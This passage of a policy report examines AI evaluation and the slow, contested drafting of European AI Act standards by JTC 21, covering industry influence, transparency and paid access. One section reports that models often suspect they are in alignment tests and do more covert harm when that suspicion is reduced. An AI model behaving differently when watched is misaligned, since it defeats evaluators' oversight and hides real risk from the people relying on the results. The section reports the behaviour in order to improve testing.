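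It is also hard to tell whether an evaluation of one copy of a system applies to another. In Ferrario's example, a provider has sold a triage system to twelve healthcare institutions. If each institution adjusts its own copy, evidence from one may not apply to the other eleven. Ferrario argues that the AI Act has no test of its own for whether two systems in use at the same time count as the same system. Until a standard includes one, a careful buyer should ask which copy the provider tested and what has changed since.

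### Models that suspect a test

An AI system may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested, so evaluators cannot assume that test results show how it usually behaves. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended.

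Models' awareness that they are being evaluated has quickly become a bigger problem. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) gave rates of such awareness of 1 to 2 per cent for Claude Sonnet 3.7, an earlier Anthropic model, and 20.6 per cent for experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. These figures come from different tests, so they do not show a precise trend. In the July 2025 exercise, the people marking the English tasks noticed only two such cases for one agent and five for the other. One agent created a false identity as instructed, then said that people should use "such simulations responsibly".

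A model's suspicion that it is being tested does not prove that it behaves differently in the test than in ordinary use. If Mythos 5.2 were just as suspicious in ordinary use, its test behaviour could still be representative. But Hobbhahn reported that models did more covert harm when researchers reduced their awareness of being tested, and less when researchers increased it. An ordinary safety test would have underestimated the risk from those models.

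Evaluators can make tests more realistic, for example by building tools that work like the real ones. They can also search a model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects it is being tested, and NAAIMES calls for them to report what they find. Suppose a model misbehaves in 14 of 1,000 runs, or 1.4 per cent. Its reasoning shows suspicion in 960 of those runs, and it misbehaves in 10 of the 960, or about 1 per cent. In the other 40 runs it misbehaves 4 times, or 10 per cent. If everyday use resembles those 40 runs, 1.4 per cent is a serious underestimate. But with so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 4 to 23 per cent, and the model may have had suspicions that it did not write down.

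Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that outside evaluators need access to a model's internals. They could then weaken the patterns associated with suspecting a test and see whether the model behaves worse. This looks like the best answer so far, because it does not depend on what the model writes. But it requires a degree of access that developers rarely give, and it may change more than the model's suspicion.

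A fixed test format helps laboratories compare results, but it could also make tests even easier for models to recognise. It would be better for a standard to specify which risks to test and how to score the results, while letting the stories, names and file layouts vary between tests.

### What a standard can require now

Enough agreement exists to standardise how people plan and report evaluations. According to UK AISI, the network's members agree that evaluators should state their objective in advance, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, estimate uncertainty and check their results for faults. They have not agreed on how flexible a report template should be. A short compulsory core, with extra pages for each type of system, would probably work for a standard.

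A standard can require all of this in clauses that use "shall". An auditor can check whether the CV company chose its metric before testing, recorded the model's version and settings, repeated the runs, compared automatic marks with human ones and kept the logs. The company would also benefit, because next year it could tell whether a lower score came from the new model or from a change in the test.

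It is hard to set a single pass mark for all AI systems. Bisconti and Galisai argue that sectors differ in how much error they can tolerate. The same system can also get very different scores depending on the test set-up and the questions used.

Raza and colleagues want to go further, with some fixed limits across many types of system. Besides their limit on unsafe actions, they would cap an agent's score for human oversight at 1 out of 4 if it obtained the required confirmation less than 80 per cent of the time. A 90 per cent threshold for chatbots' answers is already in force in China. Tiedrich argues, without proposing a number, that the gap in evaluation must close promptly because policymakers need better evidence and businesses need to know which systems they can rely on.

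Critics of a cautious approach argue persuasively that a standard made up only of reporting duties would let a company sell a bad system with an excellent report, and many buyers lack the expertise to recognise a bad system. Even an imperfect certification mark gives a regulator grounds to reject the worst systems, but buyers could mistake it for proof of safety.

Committees can set a threshold for one kind of product without waiting for a universal figure. A committee for recruitment software, for example, could set a minimum recall for each group of applicants, measured on a named version of a test set with a standard set-up. The minimum would expire after a year unless the committee renewed it. If it turned out to be too low, the mistake would affect only that kind of product, and for a limited time.

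## Who writes the standards, and who can check their work?

A committee that set a minimum recall for recruitment software would decide how many qualified applicants an employer may wrongly reject. In Europe, JTC 21, a joint committee of two private associations, would probably make that decision. There is no public list of its experts' employers.

### How long a standard takes

Experts in one of JTC 21's working groups write a working draft, and the committee's members comment on it in an internal ballot. After dealing with those comments, the group sends the draft to a public enquiry. A formal vote may follow before publication. The dates for EN 18286, the quality-management standard, show how long this can take:

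| Step | Date | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Commission requests the standards | May 2023 | |
| Working group agrees on a draft | 14 October 2025 | 29 months |
| Public enquiry closes | 22 January 2026 | 3 months |
| CEN and CENELEC adopt the standard | 12 July 2026 | Nearly 6 months |
| Citation takes effect | 14 October 2026 | 3 months |

The experts in the working group spent two years on the draft and agreed on it unanimously, according to ETUC, the European trade union confederation. But the draft then failed at the public enquiry because their countries did not accept it.

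Chinese committees also draft a text, publish it for comment and review it, but a government agency approves the result. The draft of GB/T 45654, the generative AI standard, came out in May 2024, and the final version took effect about 17 months later. EN 18286 took 12 months from agreed draft to citation, so China was not faster at that stage. Its advantage was that companies could use TC260's earlier technical document while they waited for the national standard.

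### Why the European standards are late

The JTC 21 committee's first deadline was April 2025, according to a Council of the EU presentation, *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). That month, CEN-CENELEC told Euronews (2025) that the work would extend into 2026. The Commission then set a new deadline of August 2026, but by December EN 18286 was still the only standard it had cited.

The presentation attributes the delay to the complexity of the subject, the time needed to reach consensus, and the many experts who had never drafted a standard before. Campaigners have suspected large technology companies of stalling. In *We can't 'timebox' EU’s AI standard setting, expert warns* (Bertuzzi, 2025), Adam Leon Smith, an independent expert who led some of the work, called that an "oversimplification" and said the delay was mainly due to difficult problems, such as reconciling the protection of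 fundamental rights with international standards.

The European Commission may also have contributed. It carried out its first full review of the drafts in February 2025, two months before the original deadline. It later said the main problems were the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. These are basic problems, and an earlier review would have given the committee more time to fix them.

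### The shortcut of October 2025

In autumn 2025, CEN and CENELEC took emergency measures. On 30 September, their technical boards put off any new AI project that was not directly linked to the Commission's request. Two weeks later, they adopted two more controversial measures:

- If a draft won its vote at the public enquiry, CEN and CENELEC could publish it without a formal vote.
- A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive the texts "for information and final comments".

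CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that companies urgently needed the standards and that the boards wanted them available by the end of 2026. CEN-CENELEC pointed out that every draft would still go to a public enquiry, and called the measures exceptional and temporary.

Bertuzzi (2025) reported "strong opposition" to the decision from specialists involved in the drafting. Leaders of several projects asked CEN and CENELEC to restore the normal process, according to MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025). They argued that handing drafts to a handpicked group broke the organisations' internal rules and the core principles of standardisation. According to *Speed vs Safety* (2025), a summary by the law firm CMS, the affected drafts covered trustworthiness, datasets and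 bias. These subjects involve some of the hardest judgments about people's rights, so reducing the number of people involved was risky. ETUC reported that JTC 21's chair later drew up a plan for carrying out the decision that took account of the experts' concerns.

Skipping the formal vote saves little time by itself. Under new rules, the vote takes four weeks, whereas EN 18286 needed nearly six months between the end of its enquiry and its adoption. The larger saving comes from postponing revisions, because under the October decision, comments on a draft that skipped the vote would wait for the next version of the standard. If the Commission cited such a text, a company could get a presumption of conformity by following a clause that experts had already shown to be faulty. CEN-CENELEC answered that JTC 21 would start preparing the next version immediately after publication, but this would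 help only if that version arrived much sooner than the first.

The measures did not deliver the standards by the end of 2026. EN 18286 could not use the shortcut because it had failed at the enquiry, and the work on accuracy and robustness had to start again. No one can know whether the normal process would have been even slower.

A version of the shortcut will become permanent in early 2027. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Improving the EN Development Process*, European Standards in general will then be published by default straight after a successful enquiry. The new rule is stricter in one respect, because the committee must first have considered all the comments. A formal vote will take place only if the committee makes technical changes, which gives a committee in a hurry a reason to reject a good technical suggestion. If the committee does not decide within six weeks of the enquiry, publication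 goes ahead.

### Who takes part

Hennessy and Mügge's *European standardization in flux* reports that more than 1,000 experts participate in JTC 21, more than in any other CEN-CENELEC technical committee. They join through national standards bodies, and only those bodies vote on standards the Commission has requested. The EU made this law in 2022, after the Commission complained that some multinational companies had acquired more votes in ETSI, the telecommunications standards body, than the organisations representing everybody else. The rule stops companies from accumulating votes, but their employees can still join national delegations and help write the text.

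The European Commission has no official figures on whom the experts work for, and CEN-CENELEC's online platform shows only which national body appointed each person. In March 2025, a task group within JTC 21 sent out a questionnaire, and the Commission reports that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

This result is hard to interpret because the "independents" may include consultants whose clients are technology companies. Suppose a group of 100 experts has 45 company employees, 25 independents and 30 people from universities, charities and public bodies. Company employees are a minority, but if 15 of the independents mainly advise technology companies, 60 per cent of the group has a commercial connection.

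The number of members is also a poor measure of influence. An expert whose employer pays her to attend every meeting can shape a text far more than a volunteer who reads the drafts at weekends. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, argues that a few large companies dominate the work.

The Commission defends industry's central role because turning a law into technical specifications requires technical expertise, and because companies are the main users of those specifications. Some of the groups that want more influence accept part of this argument. Most of the 200 responses to the Commission's 2025 consultation on revising the EU's standardisation law came from business associations. ETUC (2025) called this "normal", because standard-setting is mainly done by and for business, but insisted that others must be able to take part when the subject requires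 it.

The argument from expertise is strong for test methods, because an engineer who has run a CV-screening program knows which events it can record and which typing errors cause it to make mistakes. It is much weaker for deciding how many applicants the program may wrongly reject, because her experience gives her no special authority on that question and her employer has a financial interest in the answer.

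### What unions, consumer groups and small companies can change

EU law gives four organisations a right to join the committees. They represent small businesses (SBS), consumers (ANEC), the environment (ECOS) and workers (ETUC). The EU also helps to pay for their work on standards of every kind, from toys to AI:

| Organisation | Average EU funding per year |
|---|---|
| SBS | €1.65 million |
| ANEC | €1.37 million |
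| ECOS | €833,000 |
| ETUC | €366,000 |

Among these organisations, SBS leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, so a representative of small companies runs the discussions on some of the most important texts. ANEC has experts in all the working groups. ETUC and SBS started the task group on inclusiveness in January 2023, and its newsletter is one of the few regular public accounts of JTC 21's work. ECOS appears to monitor the AI work without taking much part.

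They also comment on drafts. In June 2025, ETUC's task force on AI standards met to review two drafts and sent JTC 21 joint comments, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act*. ANEC has published a checklist for judging whether a standard protects consumers' rights.

It is much harder to find out what they have changed in the texts. The draft on risk management, prEN 18228, counts interference with a fundamental right as harm and recognises charities as representatives of the people affected, which a consumer group or union might well have wanted. It also lets each provider decide how much risk is acceptable, which suits companies. The comments and minutes are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell who proposed any of these provisions. This secrecy makes it as hard for campaigners to prove that industry controls the texts as it is for CEN-CENELEC to disprove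 it.

The four organisations have less access at the international level. Hennessy and Mügge point out that some ISO and IEC committees have rejected requests from ECOS, ETUC and SBS to take part. This also weakens their influence in Europe, because JTC 21 has taken most of its published standards from ISO and the IEC. The main choices in these texts may already be settled by the time they reach a European committee.

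### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions. It argued that harmonised standards form part of EU law, as the EU's Court of Justice held in a 2016 case called *James Elliott Construction*, and that the Commission should therefore make sure that their development is open and balanced. It wanted the Commission to:

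- publish the affiliations of the experts
- make consultants declare their interests and name the clients they represent
- have minutes and working documents made public
- improve the representation of society's interests.

The Commission replied that CEN and CENELEC are private organisations with their own rules. Their code of conduct forbids participants to reveal each other's identity or affiliation without consent when they use information from outside the official minutes, and working documents must stay within the cooperating bodies. The Commission also rejected copying the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Under such a rule, no company that develops AI systems could send an expert.

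That is a good argument against banning conflicts of interest, but not against disclosing them. Publishing that an expert works for Microsoft would not remove her from the committee. The Commission also said it would have to assess how disclosure would affect CEN-CENELEC's business model. This concern makes sense for drafts, which national bodies sell, but hardly for a list of employers. A better reason for some secrecy is that people may compromise more easily when nobody can quote them. That could justify withholding who said what in a meeting while still publishing who attended.

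According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to increase civil society's participation. She reached her decision on 25 November 2026 and announced it two days later.

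The European Ombudsman nevertheless stressed that procedures for designing measures so important to EU law should be transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). She encouraged the Commission to use its means to make the standards bodies more open, and made a series of suggestions. These requests are much weaker than the publication rules the complaint asked for, and the Commission can decline to follow them.

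The Commission has leverage over CEN and CENELEC because it helps fund them, writes the requests that start their work, and is revising the law that governs them. Its request for the AI standards already requires them to report every six months on how well different groups are represented. A future request could require them to publish the figures behind those reports, including a separate figure for consultants.

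### How the Commission checks a draft

The review that the Ombudsman relied on takes place mostly inside the Commission. The Commission hires outside consultants to assess standards for many products, but it uses its own staff for AI. About a dozen officials took part in the February 2025 review. Seven officials follow JTC 21 as observers, five of them from the unit that supervises the AI Act. People in the committee told Hennessy and Mügge that officials had stepped in when texts conflicted with the Act, though Hennessy and Mügge caution that this rests on a few confidential interviews.

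The reviewers use a checklist agreed with CEN-CENELEC. Under it, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests should be reproducible, and its requirements should concern the product instead of the company's competence or resources. If the Commission applied these criteria strictly, prEN 18228 could have difficulty passing because it lets the provider set the limit for acceptable risk. But the Commission cited EN 18286, which is about how a company runs its work, so the reviewers evidently apply the checklist with some flexibility.

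### Paying to read the rules

National standards bodies sell CEN and CENELEC's standards at prices that vary by seller. JTC 21 has published or is preparing at least ten standards for the AI Act. If each cost €100, the full set would cost at least €1,000. A company selling software to large employers could easily afford that, but a job applicant who wanted to know whether a CV-screening program had treated her properly probably would not pay even for the one standard she needed.

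Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, challenged this system after the Commission refused to give them copies of harmonised standards. On 5 March 2024, the Court of Justice ruled in their favour, finding an overriding public interest in disclosing the standards because they form part of EU law.

The ruling concerned requests for documents that the European Commission holds, and did not oblige national bodies to stop charging. The Commission accepts that it has to disclose standards that form part of EU law, but argues that a standard becomes part of EU law only once the Commission has cited it in the Official Journal. On that view, the public should have been able to request EN 18286 since October 2026, but cannot use the ruling to obtain prEN 18228.

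People therefore gain a right to read a standard for free only when it is too late to change that version. Some national bodies reduce the problem by letting people read drafts online during a public enquiry. Earlier drafts, minutes and lists of participants remain unavailable to the public. According to an April 2026 letter from the European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the court did not decide whether the public interest extends to those documents.

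The revision of the EU's standardisation law could settle whether access to standards will be free. In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC presented its views on access to the member states (Council of the EU, *CEN-CENELEC role in the ESS after the Revision of 1025/2012*, 2025). If access were free, the national standards bodies would lose sales and need to replace the income, perhaps with public money or with higher membership fees, which would make it even harder for small organisations to take part.

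China's Standardization Law requires free public access to mandatory standards and requires the state to promote free access to recommended ones. Chinese national standards also normally name the organisations and individuals who drafted them, so a reader can learn more about who wrote a Chinese AI standard than about who wrote EN 18286. However, the list does not show what the drafters argued about or which companies prevailed.

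### Should private bodies decide questions about rights?

Karen Yeung and her co-author, Shaw, argue that some standards should not come from private bodies. The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* summarises their argument that well-resourced companies can shape technical standards to suit their commercial interests, which weakens protection for the people affected. Where a digital product raises serious political disagreement, they want the Commission to take charge and issue "common specifications", the technical rules it can adopt itself. They give JTC 21's work as an example.

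In a related objection, Hennessy and Mügge argue that technical expertise does not equip standards bodies to decide how much bias an algorithm may have after its developers have tried to reduce it, because that is an ethical question. When private organisations settle such questions with little oversight from parliaments or courts, the rules lose democratic legitimacy.

The standards bodies reply that their legitimacy comes from including everyone concerned and working by consensus. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, makes this argument in *Generative AI and international standardization* (2025), but concedes "limitations in practice". CEN-CENELEC says that JTC 21 has attracted the widest participation ever in European AI standardisation. The Commission adds that it reviews each standard before citing it, and that the European Parliament and member states can object afterwards.

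The October 2025 decision to let a small group finish the most sensitive drafts weakened the first part of this reply. If a private committee's rules get their legitimacy from consensus, the small group's work needs some other justification, and urgency is a poor one. The later checks are real but imprecise. The Parliament can object to all or part of a standard, but it has no practical way to vote on each choice of metric.

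Common specifications would have problems too. A dozen officials can review a set of standards, but writing specifications would take far more people and technical knowledge. Companies would also lobby the Commission instead of the committee, though this lobbying would be easier to trace because EU law gives the public a right to request the Commission's documents. The Commission does not currently plan to write common specifications for high-risk AI. It told the Ombudsman that it would reconsider if JTC 21's standards proved inadequate, and that it could issue guidance in the meantime.

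JTC 21 has partly avoided the hardest question, how much risk is acceptable, by leaving it to each provider. But the provider's managers are even less accountable to the applicants than a committee would be.

A better solution would split the work. Elected legislators, or the Commission under their supervision, could decide which groups of applicants a recruitment program must treat equally and how large a gap in wrongful rejections the law allows. JTC 21's experts could then specify how to measure the gap, how many applications to test and how to report the uncertainty.
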